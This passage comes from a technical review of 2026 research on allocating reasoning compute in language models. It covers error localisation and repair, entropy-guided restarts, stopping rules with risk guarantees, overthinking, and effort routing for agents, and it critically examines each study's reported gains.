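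For gpt-oss-120b, the correction process used an average of 10,871 tokens per problem: 10,179 for checking, 397 for locating the error, and 295 for regenerating. The first solution averaged about 530 tokens, so resuming from a prefix could save very little. The saving would matter more for long reasoning traces, but Samanta and colleagues tested ordinary step-by-step solutions, typically of 5 to 10 steps.

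Much of the gpt-oss gain came from giving the written check to the next attempt, which raised the 120-billion-parameter model's improvement from 12.0 to 22.2 points. A check that long may well contain a correct solution, in which case the model is copying an answer more than repairing a step. With the smallest Llama model, passing on the check turned a 3.1-point gain into a small loss.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which tested six small models on tasks that involve calling software tools, suggests a reason for caution with such models. After seeing a failed call and its error message, the models repeated that exact call on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the context, regardless of what the error message said. Removing the failed step from the context, as Thought-ICS does, avoids this problem.

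Locating an error also seems to require written reasoning, so it is hard to do with little compute. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a model that could see a reference solution gave little signal at the error when it only computed probabilities for the faulty text. When critics wrote out a list of errors instead, the strongest critic found a real one in well over half of the traces.

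### Where an error starts and where it shows

In the parallel-lines example, the trouble starts with the choice of method at step 3 but is easier to see later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a method around this difference in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. Ordinary forward checking tests, in order, whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted. The first step it rejects may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible.

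In one medical example, the model must explain what damages the insulin-producing cells of a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 asserts a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genetics and immune cells and are plausible by themselves. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong because furosemide is a drug. Forward checking identified step 5 as the first error, and a system that resumed there would have kept the unsupported claim from step 2.

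The method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), works backwards from the place where the trouble shows:

1. It checks whether each step follows from what came before, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first check and fails the second, PRO splits that step and the next one into smaller pieces and checks again.
3. The first problem to survive this becomes the anchor.
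4. A language model proposes steps that might be the source, and PRO keeps up to five candidates, including the anchor.
5. PRO rewrites each candidate and tests whether the rewrite removes the local inconsistency. The model then picks the most likely source.

The table compares PRO with Graph of Verification, a forward-checking method, with both running on the same models. "Errors located" is the share of faulty traces in which the method identified the first wrong step exactly, and "correct traces accepted" is the share of correct traces in which it flagged no error. People marked the errors in the grade-school traces, while the researchers inserted those in the medical traces.

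| Traces | Model | Errors located: forward → PRO | Correct traces accepted: forward → PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% → 68.1% | 94.8% → 94.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% → 76.8% | 97.4% → 90.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% → 80.7% | 95.3% → 95.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6% → 70.5% | 93.3% → 92.8% |
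| Medical | Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 71.1% |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% → 38.2% | 80.4% → 72.4% |
| Medical | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% → 42.2% | 59.1% → 48.9% |
| Medical | Llama-3.3-70B | 12.4% → 27.1% | 88.4% → 86.7% |

On medical traces, PRO located 101 more errors across the four models, but it also rejected 69 more correct traces. On grade-school mathematics the gains were small, and the largest, 12 more errors located, came with 13 more false alarms. False alarms matter less if the answer is already known to be wrong. In a synthetic addition task, PRO improved relative to forward checking as the calculations got longer, from slightly worse on the shortest problems to 9.9 points better on the longest. This is what one would expect if errors can spread further in long traces.

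The second check is not enough by itself. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO without its final comparison of candidates located only 44.9% of errors, while a version without any of the three additions located 56.3%. Wang and colleagues never resume a trace from the step PRO picks. Their accuracy measure counts a guess one step early and a guess one step late as equally wrong, but the late guess is much more harmful when a trace is resumed from it.

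Checkers that know the answer still sometimes flag a step after the first error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares checkers with and without the answer on 107 faulty traces. Checkers with the answer missed 17% of the faulty traces, compared with 38% for those without it, and named the exact first error 38% of the time, compared with 26%. But the share of flags that fell after the first error was also higher with the answer, at 35% compared with 21%.

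Some methods define the source of an error by its effect on the final answer, which avoids judging steps by their text. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for single tokens after which the estimated chance of a right answer drops. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* uses binary search to find the first step from which the model no longer recovers. It samples continuations from the middle of the trace, then moves later if some succeed or earlier if none do, so a 40-step trace needs about six tests instead of 40. Both methods need a way to tell which continuations are right, which mostly limits them to training.

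### Restarting at a jump in uncertainty

Using token entropy to choose where to cut takes much less compute. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the token with the highest entropy in a response and looks back up to five tokens for the sharpest rise in entropy. It cuts there, or at an earlier natural break, such as punctuation, if there is one within the previous ten tokens. The model rewrites everything after the cut, and the system accepts or rejects the new version by comparing its probability with that of the original.

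Ding and colleagues modified an existing method, Power Sampling, by adding one such guided rewrite for every ten rewrites with random cut points. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MATH problems rose from 72.6% to 77.6%. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the lead over the best competing method ranged from 0.51 points (one question in 198) to 10 points (three AIME problems). Eleven rewrites use only slightly more compute than ten, so the results are evidence for the guided cut.

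These results don't show that entropy can be used to find the source of an error. Wrong answers had higher entropy, but REWIND chooses its starting point by peak entropy, which separated right responses from wrong ones less well than average entropy over the whole response. REWIND also cuts at most 15 tokens before the peak. In the pen example, with 20 tokens per step, a cut based on a peak at the end of step 4 would not reach the error in step 3.

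### Repairing the step before continuing

Resuming from the first error lets the model retry the step it got wrong, but it may fail there again. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to supply a corrected step. They collected failed traces from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on GPQA Diamond and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-6 Astra located the errors and wrote a minimal repair for each.

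Across 2,478 of these errors, accuracy was 5.9% when the models continued from the prefix alone and 9.7% when they continued after the repair. The gain was 14.8 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1.6 on the harder set, where the models often went wrong again later. Accuracy without a repair is low partly because every error in a trace is counted, and the prefix before a later error still contains the earlier ones.

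When the system could repair only one error per trace, repairing the earliest gave 18.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for a random one, which supports looking for the first error. But the repairs came from a different model and can contain information that the original model lacked. In one audit, only 6 of 11 repairs were valid. Li and colleagues also didn't test restarting from scratch, so their results show that a good repair beats resampling from the same prefix but don't show whether resuming beats starting again.

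### Failures that call for something else

Some wrong answers come from unlucky sampling, and another attempt will probably fix them. In other cases the model assigns high probability to a wrong step and will keep generating it. Islah, Abbes and colleagues try to distinguish the two cases using the token probabilities of failed traces, without reading the text (*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, 2026).

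Besides retrying, their system can raise the temperature at one position, or mix the model's raw scores with those of its pre-training checkpoint, the version from before it learned to reason. Mixing can change which token is most likely, which raising the temperature cannot do. Suppose the trained model gives "70" a score of 5 and "80" a score of 4, while the checkpoint gives them 1 and 4. With a weight of 0.7 on the trained model and 0.3 on the checkpoint, the mixed scores are 3.8 and 4.0, so "80" becomes more likely than "70". If those were the only two tokens, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would pick "80" about 16% of the time before mixing and 58% afterwards.

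The system computes three features for each failed problem, puts them on a common scale and acts on the highest:

| Feature | What it measures | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Deformation spread | How widely the model and its checkpoint disagree across the trace | Mix scores at every position |
| Junction concentration | The largest disagreement divided by the average | Mix scores at one position |
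| Local displacement budget | How strongly the probabilities at the worst position respond to temperature | Raise the temperature there |

Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, 10 attempts per problem with this rule solved about as many problems as 50 retries. Each attempt takes about 1.4 times the compute of a retry, so the rule used roughly the compute of 14 retries rather than 50. This figure excludes the compute for generating the ten failed traces that supply the features, though a system that has already tried and failed will have those traces anyway.

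The rule and retrying each succeeded on 37% of attempts across all 1,423 failed problems. The rule raised success from 16.3% to 28.5% on a "steerable-hard" subset of 528 problems and lowered it by 7.2 points on the others. It can solve more problems at least once with the same average success rate, because it gains success on problems where retries usually fail and loses it on problems that a few retries would solve anyway.

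The 12.2-point gain on the subset overstates what the features contribute. Islah and colleagues put a problem in the subset if retrying failed at least half the time and some other intervention did at least 5 points better. Since the rule never chooses a retry, this selection gives it an advantage. Identifying these problems also requires running all the interventions first. The theory behind the rule is weak too, because at most of the positions where the system mixed scores, the model and the checkpoint already ranked the same token first. The approach also needs access to the pre-training checkpoint, which users of commercial models don't have. The main tests used models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

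### Resampling the answer in a puzzle solver

Researchers have also studied what a system should keep from a failed attempt when there is no text to cut. The Tiny Recursive Model is a network of a few million parameters that solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly updating two sets of numbers, an answer state and a reasoning state. Only the answer state is decoded into the filled-in grid. The network updates the reasoning state six times for each update of the answer state. It has no randomness, so rerunning it on the same puzzle produces the same failure.

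*Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) tests retries on puzzles that the network had failed: 141 out of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and 96 puzzles from a second collection, Pencil Puzzle Bench. Each puzzle got up to 16 retries. The table shows the share of these puzzles that were eventually solved.

| What each retry does | Sudoku | Pencil Puzzle Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | 74% | 16% |
| Continues with a random reasoning state | 74% | 19% |
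| Continues with a random answer state | 89% | 34% |
| Restarts with a random answer state | 88% | 40% |

Randomising the reasoning state barely helped because the network soon recomputes it from the puzzle and the answer state. A wrong answer state therefore keeps leading the reasoning back to the same mistake. Once the retry replaced the answer state, there was little reason to keep anything else from the failed run. Restarting worked about as well as continuing at this budget. With 64 retries, restarting was slightly worse on Sudoku and better on the other puzzles.

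Illouz's method also benefits from accurate failure detection. During training, part of the network learns to predict whether the grid is correct. On Sudoku, it sent 99.3% of failures for a retry and none of the solved puzzles. With up to 64 restarts, accuracy on the 1,000 puzzles rose from 85.9% to 99.4%, using about twice the compute of a single pass.

There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to language models. A language model has no separate answer state to replace, because its provisional answers are part of the same text as the reasoning that led to them. It also doesn't recompute old steps each time it writes a new one, so deleting "360 pence" from the pen trace would leave "70 pens given out" in place. Samanta and colleagues' results show that language models check their own work far less reliably than the puzzle solver does. Illouz tested only the Tiny Recursive Model,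 and left out a maze benchmark on which the model's correctness predictor is known to work poorly.

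## Choosing whether to continue, check or stop

A system can decide after each step of a trace whether the next one is worth generating, whereas a system that repairs a finished trace has already used the compute to generate all of it. Each decision to continue adds to the total compute, so where to use compute and how much to use become a single decision. In principle, the value-of-computation rule gives the stopping point, but it is hard to apply to an unfinished trace.

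### Overthinking and underthinking

A model overthinks when it continues after its answer is settled. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. A model underthinks when it stops too soon or drops a promising line of reasoning.

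In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured overthinking in six open models on mathematics, science and programming questions. They cut 92,448 traces at intervals of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.0 points below that peak.

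The 9-point drop is probably an overestimate. Each cut's accuracy comes from only 16 answers, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at all 33 cuts of a trace, the best cut would score about 75% on average, so accuracy would seem to fall 25 points by the end. This bias is smaller where a model is nearly always right, which may help explain why the drop was only 1.8 points on MATH but 17.0 on GPQA Diamond. MATH also had the largest share of tokens after the peak (78.8%), so most of the overthinking there was verbose.

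Caldarella and colleagues report an even larger effect. On AIME 2025, a Qwen3 model scored 58.3% with full traces. It scored 91.7% when an ideal rule, with access to the answers, stopped each trace at the first point where the model would have answered correctly. This rule counts a problem as solved even if the model would have been right only by a lucky guess at one step, and the traces averaged 372 steps. The scores also can't come from a single run of the 30 problems, though they would fit two full runs, or a subset of 12 problems on which the ideal rule solved four more.

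The clearest measurements of underthinking are of how often models switch approach. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), which introduced the term, reports that two reasoning models used 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones and switched approach 418% more often. Longer responses have more room for switches, but these figures imply that wrong responses also had about 1.6 times as many switches per token. Hard questions could cause both the switching and the errors. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that underthinking became more frequent as MATH problems got harder, which fits that explanation.

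Backtracking early isn't necessarily a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that in AIME 2024 traces, the first substantial backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Wrong traces stood out because they kept backtracking near the end.

A rule that prevents overthinking can cause underthinking. Caldarella and colleagues tested models that reason about images, ending each trace once its provisional answer had stayed the same for two steps. The average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of questions on which a model reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, perhaps because the rule ended some traces before the model could return to the right answer.

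Guan and colleagues also calculated what ideal stopping could achieve. Full reasoning scored 72.3% on average in their tests.

| What the ideal rule chooses | Token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For each question, no reasoning or full reasoning | 71.4% of full | 73% |
| For each question, a token limit | 35.0% of full | 76% |
| For each trace, a stopping point | 14.2% of full | 81% |

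The last row is the most optimistic, because it uses the same 16 answers to select each stopping point and to score it. Still, there is a good reason to decide within the trace, because a limit set in advance for a question cannot account for differences between traces. The share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average between two traces of the same question by the same model. Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell below the corresponding ideal.

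### A stopping rule, step by step

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give a small example of the information a stopping rule has to work with. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question asks for the older person's age in 10 years. The right answer is 109. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers asked for a provisional answer at seven points:

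| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops after two matching answers would stop at 128 tokens and return 99, which is the person's current age. A rule that waits for three would return 109, but only at 1,024 tokens. Its seven provisional answers would use four or five tokens each, leaving a net saving of fewer than ten tokens.

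Many rules use the model's confidence instead. *Compute When Worth It*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, uses two thresholds, one for stopping with an answer and one for giving up. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, describe the method in full:

1. **Signal.** At each blank line, the system measures how confident the model would be if it had to answer now, for instance from the probabilities of the tokens in a provisional answer. It may smooth this signal over several steps.
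2. **Upper threshold.** If the signal is high enough, the system stops the trace.
3. **Lower threshold.** If the signal is too low for this stage of the trace, the system gives up on the question.
4. **Forced answer.** To get an answer from a stopped trace, the system appends the words "Final Answer" and the opening of an answer box, which the model fills in.
5. **Continuation.** If the signal is between the thresholds, the model writes another step and the system checks again.

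The lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer, so a model must become more confident to earn more tokens. After ω tokens it is:

λ₋(ω) = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB)))

B is the maximum number of tokens, l and u are the lowest and highest values the threshold can take, c controls how steeply it rises, and s controls how late. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens and 0.45 after 5,000. A model with a confidence of 0.3 could therefore continue after 2,000 tokens but not after 5,000.

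Giving up on a trace is more useful when the model can't solve many of the questions. Wang and colleagues mixed questions that Qwen3-8B could and could not solve. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit, so adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. The NeurIPS version reports savings of up to 52% on AIME.

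### What the risk guarantee covers

Confidence scores don't translate directly into error rates, so someone has to decide how high the thresholds should be. Wang and colleagues let the user pick an acceptable risk ε and then set the thresholds on a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers. The guarantee has the form:

P(risk ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance that an unrepresentative calibration set leads to a bad threshold. For the upper threshold, the risk is the share of questions on which the system stops confidently with a wrong answer. For the lower one, it is how often the system gives up on a question that further reasoning would have solved. Both risks are averages over many questions, so controlling them gives no guarantee for any one question. It doesn't limit the overall error rate either, because a trace that runs to the token limit and ends in a wrong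 answer counts towards neither risk.

The method also accounts for small samples. Under the simple binomial test that Dong and colleagues use, certifying a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence from 50 questions allows at most one error. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on 50 questions, thresholds chosen without such a correction often led to more than the target risk on new questions, while corrected thresholds kept the risk below the target.

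The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set and that raising a threshold always moves risk in the same direction. Wang and colleagues also set the two thresholds one after the other, which they acknowledge makes the method less rigorous. The corrected thresholds still worked when calibrated on AIME and tested on GPQA Diamond, but the lower threshold had problems when calibrated on questions with short traces and tested on questions with long ones.

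Dong and colleagues found more failures when the type of question changed. They define risk as the share of questions that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly under the stopping rule, so accuracy can't fall by more than the risk. When they calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark for a target risk of 5% and tested them on another, the risk exceeded the target in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the risk within the target in all 18, but this requires labelled questions from the new task.

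They also compared stopping rules with a single token limit for every question, certified to the same 5% risk. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average. A small classifier that combined the confidence and stability of the provisional answers with other features saved 22.7%. Compared with the fixed limit, the classifier saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more on written-answer mathematics with the Qwen3 models, but 4.4 to 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Four rules that each used a single signal, treated as one policy, saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. Monitoring the trace therefore helps on some tasks, but a rule based only on confidence may save less than a fixed limit.

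### Redirecting a trace

MetaCtrl, from Wen and colleagues, is a separate 4-billion-parameter model that controls the reasoning model without changing it. It reads the trace at the ends of paragraphs and chooses one of four actions: continue, think faster, skip unnecessary steps, or stop and answer. For every action except continue, it adds a short instruction to the trace.

Wen and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error, comparing several controlled traces of the same problem. A wrong answer scored −1, however short its trace. A right answer scored 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, depending on how short its trace was compared with those of the other right answers. For example, traces of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens that all reached the right answer would score 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

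They trained it with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and then used it with other models. The table shows averages over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone → with MetaCtrl | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% → 59.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% → 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% → 74.1% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% → 62.1% | 45.6% |

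The controller halved token use without losing accuracy on models it never trained with, which is impressive. It also adjusted to difficulty, continuing less often on the easiest MATH problems than on the hardest (65.8% vs. 77.2% of the time) and stopping more often (15.0% vs. 5.0%).

The accuracy gains are less certain. Wen and colleagues tried four other reward settings with the 7-billion-parameter model, and these scored between 30.7% and 44.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% without a controller. The setting they chose scored 56.7% and was the only one to improve accuracy on all five benchmarks in that test. If they chose it because of those results, its lead will be partly luck. The token counts also exclude the controller, which is more than half the size of the smallest reasoning model, although Wen and colleagues report that total running time also fell substantially.

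They did not compare MetaCtrl with an ideal chooser. Guan and colleagues' calculation gives a rough idea of the gap, since their six models include both of the DeepSeek models. Ideal stopping matched full reasoning with about 86% fewer tokens, while MetaCtrl saved about half. But MetaCtrl can also change the text that follows, so ideal stopping is not strictly an upper limit for it.

### Generating, verifying or stopping

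A system that samples several complete solutions has another choice, because it can spend its next tokens on checking the solutions it has. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBa*, built a controller for this decision. In its strongest version, it works as follows:

1. The system generates two solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter model scores each one.
2. It stops generating if the leading answer has at least 60% of the votes and a score of at least 0.7. Otherwise it adds solutions one at a time, up to eight.
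3. It sends up to four of the best candidates to a 14-billion-parameter verifier.
4. It picks the final answer using a weighted sum of the votes and scores, with the most weight on the stronger verifier.

Suppose the first two solutions to the pen problem end in 4 and 14. Each answer has half the votes, so the system generates a third solution. If that also ends in 4, then 4 leads with 67% of the votes, and the system stops if the small model's score is high enough.

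Zhou and colleagues tested three generators, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning, on 1,043 mathematics and symbolic reasoning problems. They measured compute in tokens, weighting each token by the parameter count, in billions, of the model that processed it.

| Method | Accuracy | Weighted tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 75.7% | 94,000 |
| Early-stopping baseline, about three solutions on average | 83.5% | 333,000 |
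| CoBa, up to 4 solutions | 82.9% | 392,000 |
| CoBa, up to 8 solutions | 85.1% | 630,000 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 84.5% | 768,000 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 85.1% | 1,533,000 |
| Ideal choice from 16 solutions | 91.4% | 181,000 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that CoBa matched the 16-way vote with 58.9% less compute. But an eight-way vote was statistically indistinguishable from CoBa in their tests, and CoBa used 18% less compute than that. The early-stopping baseline also beat the middle version of CoBa with 15% less compute. The strongest version scored 1.6 points higher than that baseline but used 89% more compute. Verification seems to be worth the extra compute only for the last few points of accuracy.

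The ideal chooser, which finds a correct solution whenever one of the 16 is right, scored 6.2 points higher than CoBa, and 12.2 points higher on AIME 2025. CoBa has access to at most eight of the solutions, so better decisions alone could not close the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues also tried to train a controller to replace the fixed rules, but it generated little more than one solution per problem. MetaCtrl may have done better partly because it learned from the results of its own interventions, whereas they trained their controller on stored solutions.

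### Better reasoning or earlier stopping

Papers on controllers usually report final accuracy and trace length. These measures can show that a controlled model uses fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but not whether its reasoning improved or it just stopped sooner.

Suppose a model would be right 60% of the time if it had to answer after 500 tokens and 70% after 1,000, and gains nothing by continuing to its usual 2,000. One control makes the model stop at 1,000 tokens and changes nothing else. Another helps the model reach 70% after 500 tokens, but the model still writes 1,000. On a graph of final accuracy against length, both controls produce the same point, 70% at 1,000 tokens. If a researcher cuts every trace at 500 tokens, the model scores 60% with the first control and 70% with the second.

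Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran this kind of test on GPQA Diamond and 500 MMLU-Pro questions. They took pairs of traces for the same question, cut both at the same length, and recorded the model's preferred answer and whether each trace had already finished.

A prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12–17%. At equal lengths, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, with no consistent gain. The size of the stated limit had little effect. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

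A different instruction, to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer, did improve early answers. At 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from traces finishing sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither trace had finished, so the instruction seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning too. By 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

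The effort settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly affected when the model stopped reasoning. Answers from completed low- and medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort traces cut at the same length. When all traces were cut at 512 tokens, most of the lower settings' advantage came from pairs where only the lower-effort trace had finished. When neither had finished, the differences were small and none was statistically clear. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had time to finish, so the better setting depends on the deadline.

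Wen and colleagues' main results for MetaCtrl also don't show whether its instructions improve the reasoning that follows or mainly end traces before the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Comparing traces with and without MetaCtrl, cut at the same lengths, would help separate these explanations.

Carlon and colleagues also found that finishing early can make a wrong answer look certain. In 21–36% of the completed lower-effort traces, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2–12% of the high-effort traces cut at the same length. A system that used the model's confidence in a quick answer to decide whether to run a longer attempt could therefore skip that attempt on many of the questions that most needed it.

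## Dividing a budget among sub-problems, questions and agent turns

In planned allocation, the system splits a task into parts, estimates how hard each part is, and assigns effort accordingly. MetaCtrl and similar controllers instead decide what to do next without looking ahead to the remaining work. The same problem of dividing effort arises on a larger scale when a model has to share one budget among several questions or among the turns of a long agent task.

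### Planning the parts of a problem

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, built a planned system for mathematics problems:

1. The model writes several ways of splitting the problem into an ordered list of sub-problems and picks the best list.
2. It gives each sub-problem a difficulty score from 0 to 1, taking into account the solutions so far.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the model solves the sub-problem with long reasoning. Otherwise it uses its quick mode.
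4. The solution becomes part of the context for the next sub-problem, and the last solution contains the final answer.

Suppose the model splits the pen problem into its three calculations and scores them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, only the second calculation, 16 × 5, gets long reasoning.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, where SCALE split each problem into about seven parts. InftyThink is an earlier method that alternates between reasoning and summarising.

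| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trace | 57.5% | 6,839 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 53.3% | 54,719 |
| InftyThink | 70.0% | 36,640 |
| SCALE | 71.25% | 26,643 |

Xiao and colleagues report that SCALE gains up to 13.75 points and cuts compute by 33–53%, but these figures use different baselines. The 13.75-point gain is over one ordinary trace, which used about a quarter as many tokens as SCALE. The saving is relative to InftyThink. In the test with the 13.75-point gain, SCALE beat InftyThink by only 1.25 points and used 27% less compute. The saving ranged from 8% to 54% across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SCALE gained at most 1.6 points over one trace while using more than three times as many tokens.

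Splitting a problem into parts seems to be a poor use of a small token budget. In a test of different thresholds on AIME 2025, accuracy was highest (63.75%) at the lowest threshold, which sent about three quarters of the parts to long reasoning. At a threshold of 0.5, the system scored 56.25% with 21,000 tokens, slightly below the 57.5% that one ordinary trace scores with about 6,800 tokens. At 0.9, every part went to the quick mode, and accuracy fell to 25.0% with about as many tokens as the ordinary trace. The test also did not try long reasoning for every part or for randomly chosen parts. Without these controls, the results show that more long reasoning helps, but not that the difficulty scores send it to the right parts.

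*Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng et al., ICLR 2026) focuses on epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more reasoning can reduce and the only kind worth spending tokens on. A model halfway through computing 37 × 48 has this kind of uncertainty because it hasn't finished. If a user asks "Is the bank open?" without saying which bank, no amount of reasoning will settle which one they mean.

They assume that this uncertainty falls with compute roughly as a power law. If part i starts with uncertainty c_i and receives b_i units of compute, what remains is:

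u_i = c_i / b_i^β_i

A larger β_i means that compute works faster. Under the equal-gain rule, the best division is then:

b_i = (c_i · β_i / λ)^(1/(β_i + 1))

Suppose three parts each have c = 1, their β values are 3, 0.5 and 0.01, and λ is 0.001. They should get about 7, 63 and 10 units of compute. Most of the budget goes to the second part because the first needs little compute and the third barely improves with more. Bae found a similar pattern for repeated attempts at whole questions.

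The working system is much simpler than the theory. The model splits the question into parts and roughly rates their difficulty. A fixed schedule then gives more tokens to early parts than to later ones, on the assumption that uncertainty is highest at the start. On the pen problem, a schedule based on position alone would give more tokens to 7 × 12 than to 16 × 5.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on MATH-500, instruction following and travel planning. They report up to 70% higher accuracy, up to 39% fewer tokens, and an increase of up to 193.8% in their own efficiency score, which is accuracy squared divided by tokens. Because the score squares accuracy, a 70% relative rise in accuracy would increase it by 189% even with no saving in tokens. The largest gains may therefore come from tasks on which the model started with very low accuracy.

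### Choosing effort for each agent turn

An agent gets new information between the pieces of its reasoning, so a plan made at the start can quickly go out of date. *ARES* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a router, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to choose low, medium or high effort before each turn. The agent runs on gpt-oss-20b, and because all three effort levels belong to that one model, the agent can keep its KV cache when the effort changes.

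The training labels came from successful runs. Each effort level was tried three times at every turn, and the label was the lowest level that produced the same action as the successful run all three times. GPT-5 then wrote a short explanation for each label, and the router learned to write an explanation before choosing a level. In a second stage, the router learned by trial and error. A successful task earned 5 points minus the average of its per-turn penalties, which were 0.2 for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Failed tasks carried no effort penalty, so the router could not raise its score by using less effort on tasks it failed.

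The table gives success rates and total reasoning tokens. The retail and airline tasks simulate customer service, BrowseComp-Plus tests research with a search tool, and WebArena tests the use of websites.

| Benchmark | Always medium | Always high | Ares | Ares after trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 115 tasks | 47.3%, 137,000 | 54.8%, 1,007,000 | 54.8%, 652,000 | 58.5%, 476,000 |
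| Airline, 50 tasks | 42.0%, 98,000 | 38.0%, 873,000 | 36.0%, 678,000 | 42.0%, 133,000 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 150 tasks | 34.0%, 538,000 | 42.7%, 1,841,000 | 41.3%, 1,071,000 | Not tested |
| WebArena, 129 tasks | 42.6%, 538,000 | 45.0%, 2,763,000 | 46.5%, 1,512,000 | Not tested |

The 52.7% saving that Yang and colleagues emphasise is for retail tasks, compared with using high effort throughout. On airline tasks, using medium effort throughout matched the best version of Ares with 26% fewer tokens and without a router.

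The other three benchmarks are more favourable to Ares. A developer could also save tokens by running a random share of the tasks at medium effort and the rest at high. At the token counts in the fourth column, that mixture should score about 51.7% on retail, 37.6% on BrowseComp-Plus and 43.7% on WebArena. Ares beat it by about three to four points on each benchmark, or four to six tasks, which is modest evidence that the router uses high effort where it helps.

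On WebArena, the router assigned low effort to the first few turns, which often just open a page, and used high effort more as the task went on. It assigned high effort most often when the agent went back from a wrong page or changed its plan. A schedule that always favours early steps would have distributed effort in nearly the opposite way.

The token counts include the agent's reasoning but not the router's explanations. After the second stage of training, the agent used 231 reasoning tokens per turn on airline tasks, so an explanation of several sentences would add noticeably to the total, although a much smaller model writes it.

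### Estimating whether reasoning pays off later

Ares's labels depend on whether the agent takes the same action as in a successful run, so they don't measure what happens afterwards, such as the several turns it might take to repair a hasty change to a calendar. A different but equally good action would count as a failure.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, measure the later effects directly. During training, they restore the agent to the same state twice and let it finish the task, once with a short reasoning allowance for the next turn and once with a long one. A small network learns to predict the difference in final quality, Q, and the proportional saving in total processing, G. When the agent is working, it reasons at length if:

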